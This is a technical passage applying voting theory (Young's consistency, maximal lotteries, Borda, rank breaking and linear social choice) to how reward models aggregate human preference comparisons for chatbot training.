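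The paper assumes that, given the correct outcome, the ballots are independent and all follow the same distribution. Without independence the idea is empty, because every voting rule is then a maximum-likelihood rule for some distribution. With it, every scoring rule still qualifies, whether the outcome is a winner or a ranking. To see this for winners, suppose that when $w$ is the correct winner, the probability of ballot $i$ is proportional to $2^{s_i(w)}$, where $s_i(w)$ is the number of points the ballot gives $w$. The probability of all the ballots is then proportional to

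$$\prod_i 2^{s_i(w)}=2^{\sum_i s_i(w)},$$

which is highest for the alternative with the most points. Kemeny's rule has a noise model too. Condorcet supposed that a voter ranks each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, and Young later showed that the most likely ranking under this model is Kemeny's.

Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that if a rule returns the same outcome for two groups of voters but a different one when the groups merge, it cannot be a maximum-likelihood rule for that kind of outcome. The probabilities of independent ballots multiply, so an outcome that maximises the probability of each group's ballots also maximises the probability of all the ballots together.

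Whether a rule passes this test can depend on what counts as the outcome. Single transferable vote (STV) repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choices.

| Voters | Ballots | First places for A, B, C | STV result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 | 3 C ≻ A ≻ B, 4 A ≻ B ≻ C, 6 B ≻ A ≻ C | 4, 6, 3 | C drops out, then A beats B 7–6 |
| Other 13 | 3 B ≻ A ≻ C, 4 A ≻ C ≻ B, 6 C ≻ A ≻ B | 4, 3, 6 | B drops out, then A beats C 7–6 |
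| All 26 | | 8, 9, 9 | A drops out first |

A wins in both groups but comes last when they are merged, so STV is not a maximum-likelihood rule for winners. But the two groups rank B and C differently, so the example does not show that STV fails to be a maximum-likelihood rule for rankings. Conitzer and Sandholm construct a noise model for which STV returns the most likely ranking.

Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia (2009), in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, describe a general class of rules called simple ranking scoring functions, which give points to every possible output ranking for each ballot and return the rankings with the highest total. They show that a neutral rule belongs to this class exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood rule for rankings. A maximum-likelihood rule can be written as a scoring function by using the logarithm of each ballot's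 probability as its points. Conversely, a neutral scoring function can be written as a maximum-likelihood rule by making each ballot's probability proportional to $e$ raised to the number of points, because neutrality ensures that the constant of proportionality is the same for every ranking. They also show that STV belongs only to the composite version of this class, in which further scores break ties. Xia and Conitzer, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders*, extend the likelihood approach to ballots with gaps, using models in which each pair of alternatives is compared, or left incomparable, independently of the others.

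The same reasoning applies to a reward model if we treat whole reward functions as the alternatives. Let $L(r;D)$ be the total loss of reward function $r$ on dataset $D$. Losses add up over data, so

$$L(r;D_1+D_2)=L(r;D_1)+L(r;D_2).$$

If some $r^*$ has the lowest loss on both batches, it also has the lowest loss on their union, and any function that ties with it there must tie with it on each batch. The best fits to the union are therefore exactly the functions that best fit both batches. This is Young's consistency axiom with reward functions in place of alternatives. It holds for any network architecture, provided training finds the minimum and any penalty on large rewards grows in proportion to the data. With a penalty of fixed size, merging two identical batches would widen the gaps between rewards.

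For example, suppose A beats C 20–10 and B beats C 3–2 in one batch, while A beats C 40–20 and B beats C 90–60 in another. Each batch gives A a reward of 0.69, B 0.41 and C 0. Combining the batches gives the same rewards, however unequal the numbers of comparisons are.

But this agreement is very demanding, because with $m$ responses, all $m-1$ independent gaps between rewards must match. In the two-batch counterexample, the orders agreed, but A led C by 0.69 in one batch and by 2.20 in the other. The batches shared no best fit, so consistency of the reward function didn't prevent the order from reversing.

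In Young's proof, the profiles in which A wins under a consistent rule form a convex cone. The datasets for which a particular reward function is the best fit also form a convex cone. But many different reward functions put A first, and the union of their cones need not be convex.

### The size of the gaps

Rescaling the points under a scoring rule doesn't change the winner, but multiplying every reward by ten can change a chatbot substantially, because reinforcement learning raises the average reward of its responses. If the chatbot can't improve on two prompts at once, training favours the one with the larger reward gap.

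Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the best policy gives response $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model. A lead of $\Delta$ in reward therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

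In the earlier example with many ties, labelling each tie one half gave a gap of 1.3, the Rao–Kupper model gave 2, and discarding the ties gave 3.1. All three methods put the same response first, so an axiom about winners can't distinguish between them. But with $\beta=1$ and two responses that start out equally likely, the better response is 3.7, 7.4 or 22 times as likely as the other after training, so the way a developer handles ties also affects how strongly training favours the better response.

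### A chatbot as a lottery

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so its policy is a lottery over responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a voting rule designed to return lotteries, and they recommend maximal lotteries. A lottery $p$ is maximal if

$$\sum_x p(x)M(x,y)\geq 0\quad\text{for every alternative }y.$$

On average, at least as many voters prefer a maximal lottery's result to any alternative $y$ as prefer $y$ to that result. In Lederer's seven-ballot example, the lottery ties with A, B and C and beats D. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. A maximal lottery always exists, because the margins define a symmetric zero-sum game and the maximal lotteries are its optimal mixed strategies.

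Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, derive this rule from two kinds of consistency:

- Population-consistency requires that if two groups both accept a lottery, the merged group must accept it too.
- Composition-consistency concerns clones, which are alternatives that stand next to each other on every ballot. The rule must first treat them as one alternative, then divide that alternative's probability as it would if the clones were the only options.

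"Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice" proves that a rule satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency if and only if it returns all the maximal lotteries. The theorem covers rules that return a convex set of lotteries, are continuous, respect a unanimous preference between two alternatives, and almost always return a single lottery. No rule that returns plain sets of winners under these conditions can satisfy both axioms.

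Population-consistency is weaker than Young's axiom because it lets the merged group accept additional lotteries. Maximal lotteries satisfy the weaker axiom but not Young's. For example, the three ballots A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B form a cycle whose only maximal lottery gives each alternative probability 1/3. The reverse cycle has the same maximal lottery. When the six ballots are combined, every pair is tied, so every lottery is maximal, whereas Young's axiom would allow only the equal one.

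*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves the theorem again for finite numbers of voters. It also shows that the theorem needs an infinite supply of possible alternatives. With any finite supply of five or more, some other rule satisfies both axioms and sometimes accepts lotteries that are not maximal, though the lotteries such rules accept are close to maximal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider responses up to a fixed length, of which there are finitely many, so the theorem supports their proposal only approximately.

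To train a chatbot this way, they look for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\min_b\sum_a\pi(a)\left(P(a\succ b)+\tfrac12P(a\sim b)\right),$$

where $P(a\succ b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ and $P(a\sim b)$ is the share who are indifferent. The solution is a maximal lottery. An existing family of methods, Nash learning from human feedback, has nearly the same objective but omits the term for ties. The two coincide if indifferent annotators choose at random.

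Their experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and a single prompt asking for a favourite colour. Each dataset has 2,048 simulated comparisons. They trained one copy with a reward model and standard reinforcement learning, and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method that approximates maximal lotteries.

| Simulated population | With a reward model | With self-play |
|---|---|---|
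| 2 red ≻ green ≻ blue, 3 blue ≻ red ≻ green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| A balanced cycle of three people | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results confirm that the algorithms behave as the theory predicts in a tiny setting, but they are not evidence about which chatbot people would prefer. The first result also depends on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Red's fitted reward is only about 0.31 higher than blue's, so with $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, red would end up 1.4 times as likely as blue. With $\beta=0.05$, it would be about 500 times as likely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that red dominates only when the penalty is negligible, but argue that a larger penalty only leaves the chatbot partway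 between the reward model's favourite and an unaligned starting model.

They also present maximal lotteries as robust to irrelevant alternatives, which is true only in a limited sense. In the cyclic population, two of the three people prefer red to blue, so removing green raises red's probability in the maximal lottery from 1/3 to 1 and lowers blue's from 1/3 to 0.

Randomising seems more acceptable for a chatbot than for an election. Brandl and colleagues expect lotteries to be very controversial in high-stakes elections but suggest them for frequent choices, such as which song an internet radio station plays next. However, a maximal lottery does not represent minorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, it always gives that answer. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that person's favourite, would give the other answer 49% of the time. Random dictatorship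 satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency, so anyone who wants a chatbot to reflect disagreement in proportion has a reason to reject composition-consistency.

### Strength of preference and the case for the Borda rule

Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat red's victory over blue as an obvious failure. In a paper that appeared shortly before theirs, Maskin uses an example with the same structure to argue for the Borda rule. In his example, 45% of voters rank $x \succ z \succ y$ and 55% rank $y \succ x \succ z$, so $x$ corresponds to red, $y$ to blue and $z$ to green. The Borda rule elects $x$, though a majority prefers $y$.

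Maskin's defence is that the position of $z$ carries information about strength of preference. The voters who prefer $x$ to $y$ rank $z$ between them, while those who prefer $y$ to $x$ do not. Suppose an observer has no prior information that distinguishes the alternatives, so every way of assigning a given set of utilities to them is equally likely. Then the expected utility gap between $x$ and $y$ is larger for a voter who ranks $z$ between them than for one who doesn't.

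This doesn't yet show that red should win. Let $g_1$ be the expected gap in utility between a person's first and second choices, and $g_2$ the gap between the second and third. If utilities are comparable between people, the two who prefer red would gain a total of $2(g_1+g_2)$ if red won instead of blue, and the three who prefer blue would gain a total of $3g_1$ if blue won instead of red. Red is therefore better if $2g_2>g_1$. This holds if the gaps are equal, as they are in the Borda rule's points, but not if people care mostly about getting their favourite.

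Maskin reaches equal spacing through axioms instead. He proves that a continuous rule that returns a ranking for every profile of strict rankings is the Borda rule if and only if it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, his weak ranking consistency, positive responsiveness and his modified version of Arrow's condition. The modified condition takes account of the alternatives ranked between a pair. Positive responsiveness means that raising $x$ relative to $y$ on some ballots never lowers $x$ relative to $y$ in the result, and breaks a tie between them in favour of $x$. Maskin notes that none of these axioms compares one person's preferences with another's, yet under the resulting rule a two-place preference exactly cancels two one-place preferences.

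The argument is plausible for colours but weaker for chatbot responses. A developer who generates the responses often knows a lot about them, so they are not interchangeable in advance. Still, the majority's preference for blue doesn't by itself show that red is the wrong answer, since majority rule ignores any information in the rankings about how strong the preferences are.

Maskin's argument, even if correct, doesn't justify the size of Bradley–Terry rewards. If Borda scores measure how much people value a response, the natural reward is the share of comparisons it wins, which can't exceed 1. With two responses, raising the winner's share from 90% to 99.9% adds less than 0.1 to its reward, but increases the gap between their Bradley–Terry rewards from 2.2 to 6.9. Both methods rank the responses in the same order, but reinforcement learning would put much more weight on near-unanimous preferences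 with Bradley–Terry rewards.

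## Do the axioms keep their force when comparisons are missing because nobody asked?

Consistency loses much of its force here because the argument for it is based on two committees that have each considered every alternative. But in annotation, software usually selects which responses a person sees. Two batches of comparisons can therefore differ both in who answered and in what they were asked, and merging the batches mixes these differences.

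### What the axiom costs

Suppose X has won 600 of its 1,000 comparisons and Y has won 9 of its 10, against similar opponents. X is far ahead on net wins, 200 to 8, because the software showed it a hundred times as often. Y's record is unlikely to be luck, since a response with a true win rate of 60% would win at least 9 of 10 comparisons only about 5% of the time.

Changing the points doesn't solve the problem. When every ballot is a single comparison, the four axioms leave only rules with a fixed number of points for a win and for a loss. Let a win earn 1 point and a loss cost $t$ points. A response with $n$ comparisons and a win rate of $p$ then scores

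$$n\,[\,p-t(1-p)\,]=n(1+t)\left(p-\frac{t}{1+t}\right).$$

The fraction $t/(1+t)$ works as a pass mark for a response's win rate. Responses with a higher win rate tend to gain points as they are shown more often, and those with a lower one tend to lose points. Net wins set the pass mark at 50%. With $t=4$ it rises to 80%, and Y beats X by 5 points to −1,000. But a response that won 1 of 10 comparisons now scores −35 and ranks above one that won 790 of 1,000, which scores −50.

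Ranking by win rate avoids this, but it violates consistency, as an earlier example with two batches showed. It also gives a perfect score to a response that won its only comparison. Win rates ignore the strength of the opponents, and so does every scoring rule. Csató gives an example. In one round A beats D, and B and C sit out. In the next, A ties with B, and C ties with D. B tied with a winner and C with a loser, so B seems to deserve the higher rank. But an anonymous and neutral method that scores each round separately and then combines the scores must rank B and C equally, because their positions in each round are symmetrical.

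Applying the axiom only when every response has had the same number of comparisons gives the order preservation described earlier, and Csató proves that no ranking method can satisfy both this restricted axiom and self-consistency. The proof uses two batches of comparisons. In the first, the pairs A–B, A–D, B–C and C–D all end in ties. In the second, C beats A and B, and D ties with both. Each response has two comparisons per batch, and A and B are level in each batch. In the combined data, B has a tie with C where A has only a tie with D, and C has a better record than D. Self-consistency therefore requires B to rank above A, but order preservation keeps them level.

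Dai and Fleisig's version of consistency for reward models requires that if every sufficiently large subset of the evaluators scores one response above another by some margin, the whole population must do so too. No method can violate this as written, because the whole population is one of its own large subsets. Restricting the condition to smaller subsets would make it a real constraint, but it still wouldn't account for which pairs each subset saw.

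### Balancing the questions

The simplest solution is to compare every pair equally often. Net wins, win rates and the Bradley–Terry fit then agree, as shown earlier, and the committee argument applies again. However, this requires many comparisons, since nine responses make 36 pairs.

*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) studies an idealised platform that learns the whole population's exact opinions about any small set of alternatives it asks about. If the platform asks about two alternatives at a time, it must still ask about every pair in the worst case to be sure of the Borda winner. With three alternatives, the best method that asks about two of the three pairs can guarantee only a 50% chance of naming the winner. The best guarantee from asking about one pair is 1/3, the same as guessing.

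Finding a Condorcet winner takes far fewer comparisons. The platform can run a knockout tournament and then compare the survivor with every response it has not yet faced. With nine responses, this takes at most 13 of the 36 pairs. Asking about three responses at a time also reduces the number of questions, because each answer settles three pairs and twelve well-chosen triples cover all 36.

### Weighting by exposure

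A developer who knows the probability $q(x,y)$ that the software shows $x$ and $y$ together can correct for it afterwards by giving each comparison between them a weight of $1/q(x,y)$. On average, the weighted wins are then proportional to the Borda count. In the example of X and Y, each of Y's comparisons would weigh a hundred times as much as each of X's, and Y would lead by 800 net wins to 200.

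The correction makes the result noisier. If one of Y's nine wins had been a loss, Y's weighted total would have been 600. Weighting also can't make up for the missing data on a pair that the software never shows.

Weights fixed in advance preserve consistency, since weighted points still add up when batches merge, but they violate neutrality in its usual form. If X and Y are swapped on every ballot while the weights stay attached to the old names, the winners need not swap. A natural fix is to include in each ballot the probability that the pair was shown, as in "A beat B, in a pair shown 1% of the time". Renaming a response then moves its probabilities with it, much as Csató's definition of neutrality renames players together with their match records.

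But the repair weakens the theorem. Ballots with different probabilities now have different shapes, and the axioms allow any weighting of the shapes, so a rule can weight by $1/q$ or ignore exposure altogether. The case for $1/q$ is statistical and doesn't rely on Young's axioms.

Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, analyse a closely related method. Each voter ranks a random set of $\ell$ candidates, and each candidate's points are divided by the number of voters who ranked it. On average this reproduces the score that some positional scoring rule would give on full rankings. If $\ell=2$ and only the winner of a pair earns a point, a candidate that a voter would have put in place $p$ of $m$ earns on average

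$$\frac{m-p}{m-1}$$

from that voter. This is the Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1.

For pairs, their method ranks by win rate. It violates consistency because wins are divided by the observed number of comparisons, which changes when batches merge. Yet the rule it estimates, the Borda rule on full rankings, satisfies consistency. In their simulations, a few hundred voters were usually enough for a good approximation, and random sets mostly worked better than asking voters for their $\ell$ favourites.

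### Treating the answers as a sample

That suggests a third reply : apply the axioms to the complete rankings people hold, and treat the comparisons as a sample from them.

 

Consistency then constrains the rule a developer is trying to estimate. Chance or uneven questioning can still reverse an estimate when batches merge, but such a reversal doesn't show that the rule itself violates consistency.

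This reply limits which rules a developer can use, because among scoring rules that reward higher places, only the Borda rule has results that can be worked out from pairwise comparisons alone. The next table shows why plurality results cannot.

| Ballots | Every pair | First places for A, B, C | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C, C ≻ B ≻ A, A ≻ C ≻ B, B ≻ C ≻ A | 2–2 | 2, 1, 1 | A |
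| A ≻ C ≻ B, B ≻ C ≻ A, B ≻ A ≻ C, C ≻ A ≻ B | 2–2 | 1, 2, 1 | B |
| A ≻ B ≻ C, C ≻ B ≻ A, B ≻ A ≻ C, C ≻ A ≻ B | 2–2 | 1, 1, 2 | C |

Someone who sees only the pairs can't tell these three electorates apart. Halpern and colleagues prove that larger questions don't help identify the plurality winner either. Even a platform that knows how the whole population orders every set of $m-1$ alternatives can't guarantee better than a $1/m$ chance of naming that winner. Asking about triples does make some other rules available. So a developer who chooses to collect pairs has already largely chosen the Borda rule.

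### Two views of an unfinished ballot

This assumes that people have complete rankings to sample from. Kruger and Terzopoulou give an example of someone who doesn't. A traveller goes to the seaside only in summer and to the mountains only in winter. The traveller can compare a hotel in either place with one in the city, but can't compare a seaside hotel with a mountain hotel because they are never options in the same season. The gap is part of the traveller's opinion, so filling it in would mean inventing a preference.

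Terzopoulou holds that people who submit incomplete ballots have no preference between the options they leave uncompared. The thesis applies this even to two board games that someone has never played, where a little experience might produce a clear preference. This is reasonable for a group that has to decide now with the opinions it has, but harder to accept for an annotation project, where the developer chose not to ask and still could.

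On the other view, a voter who casts a partial ballot has a full ranking, which is one of the ballot's possible completions. *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020) defines a completion of a profile as the result of completing every ballot in it. A possible winner wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner wins in all of them. Halpern and colleagues cite Konczak and Lang (2005) for this approach.

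The jumper ballots have twelve completions if the unranked answers all belong below the ranked ones. Omar's last three answers can come in six orders and Ruth's last two in two. The Borda rule gives these results:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions in which it wins alone | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Completions in which it wins or ties for first | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

All four answers are possible winners, counting ties, and none is a necessary winner. This result reflects how little three short ballots establish, but it isn't a training target. A developer who needs a number has to assume which completions of the ballots are likely, and the averaged scores rely on such an assumption.

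Which view fits depends on why a comparison is missing, and developers often can't tell that from the ballot alone. They could ask annotators to compare a sample of the missing pairs. Annotators who had not been asked before should give clear answers, while those who cannot compare the two responses may just choose at random.

### When splitting a ranking gives the wrong answer

If hidden rankings do exist, the way a developer splits partial rankings into pairs can determine whether the resulting estimate is statistically consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the data grow. This property is unrelated to Young's axiom of the same name. Some ways of splitting rankings give inconsistent estimates, whose error remains however many people take part.

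Suppose responses B and C are equally good and A's true reward is $\log 3\approx 1.10$ higher, which makes A three times as likely to be chosen as either one. Annotators rank them according to the Plackett–Luce model, so A beats B in 75% of rankings. The table shows what Bradley–Terry training would learn from unlimited data.

| What the developer splits into pairs | Share of A–B comparisons that A wins | Fitted gap |
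|---|---|---|
| Full rankings, all pairs | 75% | 1.10 |
| Full rankings, neighbouring places only | 69% | 0.81 |
| The favourite, which beats the other two | 75% | 1.10 |
| The worst, which loses to the other two | 82% | 1.50 |

Comparing only responses in neighbouring places understates A's lead over B because it leaves out rankings with A and B at opposite ends, and A wins six out of seven of those. Asking only for the worst response overstates the lead. This method compares A with B only when one of them comes last. B comes last in 45% of rankings and A in 10%, so A wins 9 of every 11 comparisons.

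The bias can change the order. For example, we can add a response D that is four times as likely to be chosen as either B or C. Annotators fully rank D, B and C, but name only the worst of A, B and C. The fitted lead over B is $\log 4\approx 1.39$ for D and 1.50 for A, so A ranks above D even though D is the better response. More data of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove that using all pairs from full Plackett–Luce rankings gives the right answer as the number of rankings grows. They also prove that using only pairs in neighbouring places works only if all the alternatives are equally good. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) likewise warns that splitting rankings into pairs can fail when the rankings are partial, although it works for full ones.

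Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain which pairs are safe to use. They define a separator as an alternative that is ranked above or below every other alternative, with at least one below it. The developer keeps only a separator's wins over the alternatives below it and gives those wins equal weight. In one of their examples, a partial ranking of six items yields thirteen pairs but has only two separators, which leaves six usable pairs. A ballot that names only the worst response has no separator, so it yields no usable pairs.

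Khetan and Oh recommend giving each win by a separator in place $p$ among $\kappa$ alternatives a weight of $1/(\kappa-p)$, so that each separator's wins have a total weight of 1. Omar's ballot has one separator, Ruth's has two and Tessa's has three, so the ballots weigh 1, 2 and 3, the same as the number of choices each contributes under Plackett–Luce. In simulations with top-truncated ballots, this weighting was as accurate as fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly, and more accurate than weighting all pairs equally.

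In another of their simulations, each person saw 128 of 1,024 items and produced a partial ranking with eight separators. The separator method's error kept falling in proportion to the number of people. A method that used the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not converge to the true values, although biased methods of this kind can do better when data are scarce.

These guarantees need two assumptions. The first is that the Plackett–Luce model describes how people rank. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) reports that for random utility models in general, no way of splitting rankings into pairs is sure to converge, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that Plackett–Luce fitted a set of 5,000 sushi rankings poorly. The second assumption, which Khetan and Oh make, is that the developer fixes the shape of each ballot in advance. Omar, however, decided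 to stop after one answer. If people stop early because they dislike everything else, the length of a ballot carries information that the method ignores.

### What annotators could gain by leaving comparisons out

People may also leave gaps on purpose. Kruger and Terzopoulou distinguish omission, which means withholding a preference one has, from addition, which means reporting a preference one doesn't have, and flipping, which means reporting the opposite of what one thinks. They prove that a positional scoring rule gives no reason for a given kind of misreport exactly when

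$$s_{\text{true}}(x)-s_{\text{true}}(y)\ \geq\ s_{\text{false}}(x)-s_{\text{false}}(y)$$

whenever the voter prefers $x$ to $y$. In words, no misreport of that kind may increase the lead that a ballot gives to a preferred alternative. The result also covers groups of any size whose members share the same preferences. It gives the following verdicts on the four rules introduced earlier:

| Rule | Omission | Addition | Flipping |
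|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Cumulative | Never pays | Can pay | Can pay |
| Veto | Can pay | Never pays | Can pay |
| Stepwise | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

The only positional scoring rule that prevents both omission and addition is the one that always declares a tie. If neither adding nor removing other comparisons can increase A's lead over B, that lead must be the same amount, $\delta$, on every ballot that puts A above B. By neutrality, any alternative leads any other ranked below it by $\delta$. On the ballot A ≻ B ≻ C, A leads B by $\delta$ and B leads C by $\delta$, so A leads C by $2\delta$. But that lead must also be $\delta$, so $\delta$ is zero. Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that preventing both omission and flipping is impossible too.

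Omission is easier to prevent in the narrower case where voters leave candidates out to gain an advantage. *Scoring Rules and Scoring Runoff Systems* (Kamwa, 2020) considers large elections with three candidates in which voters can choose to name only their favourite. If every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, Kamwa's formulas imply that some group could gain by naming only its favourite in about 37% of elections under pessimistic Borda and 18% under averaged Borda. Nobody ever gains this way under optimistic Borda, which agrees with the earlier result about the modified Borda count.

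Annotators with no stake in the result may omit comparisons to save effort, and Kruger and Terzopoulou note that this can deprive a crowdsourcing project of important data. Requiring an answer for every pair stops people from withholding preferences, but it also makes people without a preference report one, which adds the same false comparison to the data as deliberate addition would.

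## Do the axioms apply to a model that must score responses nobody ranked?

Young's axioms don't apply in their original form, because they are about alternatives that appear on ballots, while a reward model mostly scores responses that no annotator has seen. The model scores these responses using features that many responses share, so a judgement about one response also changes the scores of others. The Borda result for balanced comparisons doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that each response's score can be set independently.

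Dai and Fleisig divide reward modelling into two problems: extending people's judgements to new outputs and combining judgements that conflict. Voting theory deals with the second, but they think RLHF research has focused almost exclusively on the first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that a reward model must generalise simultaneously to new responses, new prompts and people who were not among the annotators.

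### Neutrality and anonymity

Suppose a chatbot writes two new answers to the jumper question. E recommends cold water and F recommends bleach. Nobody has ranked either, so swapping their names leaves every ballot unchanged, and neutrality requires E and F to get the same score. The same argument applies to any two unranked responses, so a neutral rule cannot generalise.

Letting a response's features move with its name makes neutrality easy to satisfy but too weak for the proof of Young's theorem. The condition then requires only that the score depend on the features and not on an arbitrary label, which is true of almost any reward model. An and Du describe how designers can build such symmetries into a network's architecture. Young's proof, however, swaps two alternatives on the ballots and keeps everything else fixed. If the features move too, the swap produces a different election, and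 the axiom no longer forces points to depend only on position. Without neutrality, there may be no points at all, as Myerson showed with his coloured cards.

Features can also rule out some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is a multiple of that feature. The middle response can never come first or last, so four of the six possible rankings are unavailable whatever the annotators report.

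Anonymity still holds when responses share features, because the usual loss ignores who made each comparison. But a developer may have good reasons to give it up. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 40, but 80 of the 100 annotators are. If 48 of the younger annotators and 4 of the older ones prefer A to B, A wins 52–48. Weighting the two age groups equally, to match the users, reduces A's share to 40%.

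Recomputing such weights for each batch also violates consistency. Suppose all 10 younger annotators and 9 of the 90 older ones prefer A in one batch, and 9 of the 90 younger ones and all 10 older ones prefer A in another. With equal weight on each age group, A wins both batches with 55%. In the combined data, only 19 of the 100 annotators in each group prefer A, so B wins with 81%.

Weighting annotators by skill also conflicts with anonymity. If one response really is better and annotators make independent mistakes, maximum likelihood gives each vote the weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the annotator's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time counts about 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60%. This is sensible for questions of fact, but for questions of taste or values it requires the developer to decide whose opinions are correct.

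### Prompts that one or two people judged

Consistency and continuity barely constrain the result for a prompt with two responses and two annotators. Consistency imposes no constraint if the annotators disagree. Continuity concerns large numbers of copied ballots, so it does not help a developer who has only two ballots and cannot afford to collect more.

Shared features can overturn even a unanimous result on such a prompt. Suppose a reward model's only feature is length. Three annotators compare two answers about wool, and all prefer the shorter one. Fifteen others compare two answers about tax, and ten prefer the longer one. If the difference in length is the same for both prompts, the longer answer has won 10 of 18 comparisons, so the model scores longer answers higher on both. Counting each wool comparison twice would give shorter answers 11 wins to 10, but the model would then contradict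 the majority on tax.

So the prompts are not really separate elections. The best-fitting reward function as a whole still satisfies consistency, as shown earlier, but this doesn't guarantee that the function will match what three people agreed about wool.

### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues give the simplest model of an election with shared features and call it linear social choice. Each response $c$ has a known list of $d$ features, $x_c$, and a reward function is a list of weights, $\theta$, with

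$$r_\theta(c)=\langle\theta,x_c\rangle=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j x_{c,j}.$$

This resembles a reward model in which a frozen language model supplies the features and training adjusts only the last layer. Each annotator also has a list of weights, hidden from the developer, and reports the complete ranking those weights produce. The voting rule must return a feasible ranking, meaning one that some $\theta$ can produce.

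The paper tests two familiar conditions, Pareto optimality, which here means respecting every unanimous preference, and pairwise majority consistency. Every standard voting rule satisfies Pareto optimality when there are no features. Once features are introduced, pairwise majority consistency applies only if the majority ranking is feasible.

With features, a large class of rules fails both. The rules in question choose $\theta$ to minimise

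$$\sum_{a\neq b} n_{a\succ b}\,\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a\succ b}$ is the number of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The theorem covers every loss $\ell$ that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. That includes the Bradley–Terry loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss.

The proof starts from three responses that two camps rank in opposite orders, and adds a near-copy of each. Both camps prefer one of the copies to its original, but the difference is so small that it hardly affects the loss. The larger disagreements therefore mostly determine the fit, which can score that copy below its original. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof uses one wrong vector, which is easy to correct.

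Hollender and Kraiczy point out that copying a single response is enough. Suppose two annotators each have the weights (1, 3), which give the ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C, and a third has (−1, 0), which give D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons gives $\theta\approx(0.32,\,0.22)$.

| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.86 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.54 |
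| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (−0.02, 0.01) | −0.004 |
| E, which nobody ranked | (−2, 1) | −0.41 |

All three annotators prefer D to C, but the model puts C first. It also fails the majority condition, because two of the three share a feasible ranking that the model doesn't return.

The last row is more worrying than the 0.004 gap between two nearly identical answers, which would be easy to ignore. E differs from C in the same direction as D does, but a hundred times further, so all three annotators would prefer E to C. The model scores E 0.41 lower than C and predicts that 60% of people would prefer C. The error, too small to notice on the training data, is substantial on a response nobody ranked.

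Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the length of $\theta$. The annotators disagree about every pair except C and D, and large weights would add a large loss for contradicting the dissenter, which keeps $\theta$ short. Pairs whose features are far apart have the most influence on the direction of $\theta$, so C and D, which are about a hundred times closer together than A and C, have little.

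### A rule that satisfies both conditions

Ge and colleagues first try replacing each pair's votes with the majority's verdict before minimising the loss. This restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, which no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy in this model.

The proof uses five annotators and nine responses with four features. One response, at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5), beats each of the others by majority. Each of the other eight has one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the rest zero, so one of them always scores the largest absolute weight in $\theta$. The majority favourite scores at most four-fifths of that, so it can never come first. For any response the rule ranks above the favourite, there is a set of ballots with the same majorities in which every annotator prefers the favourite to that response.

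Their solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It keeps only the feasible rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that come first in at least one of these rankings, it puts the one with the most majority wins first. It then fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier choices fixed. One can compute the ranking of $m$ responses by solving on the order of $m^2$ small linear programs.

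The rule that replaces Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies both conditions and two more: a response that most annotators rank first comes first, and moving the winner up on someone's ballot never makes it lose first place. But the rule can violate even a weak form of consistency, the main axiom in Young's theorem. The weak form requires that if two groups produce the same complete ranking, their combined ballots produce it too. In an example with seven responses, a group of five annotators and a group of three produce the same ranking, with *a* first and *b* second, but their combined ballots put *b* above *a*.

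The linear version of Kemeny's rule, which chooses only among feasible rankings, satisfies this weak form of consistency and the majority condition, but it can rank a response above one that everyone prefers to it. Restricting the rule to rankings that respect unanimous preferences fixes this Pareto failure, but the rule then no longer satisfies the weak form of consistency.

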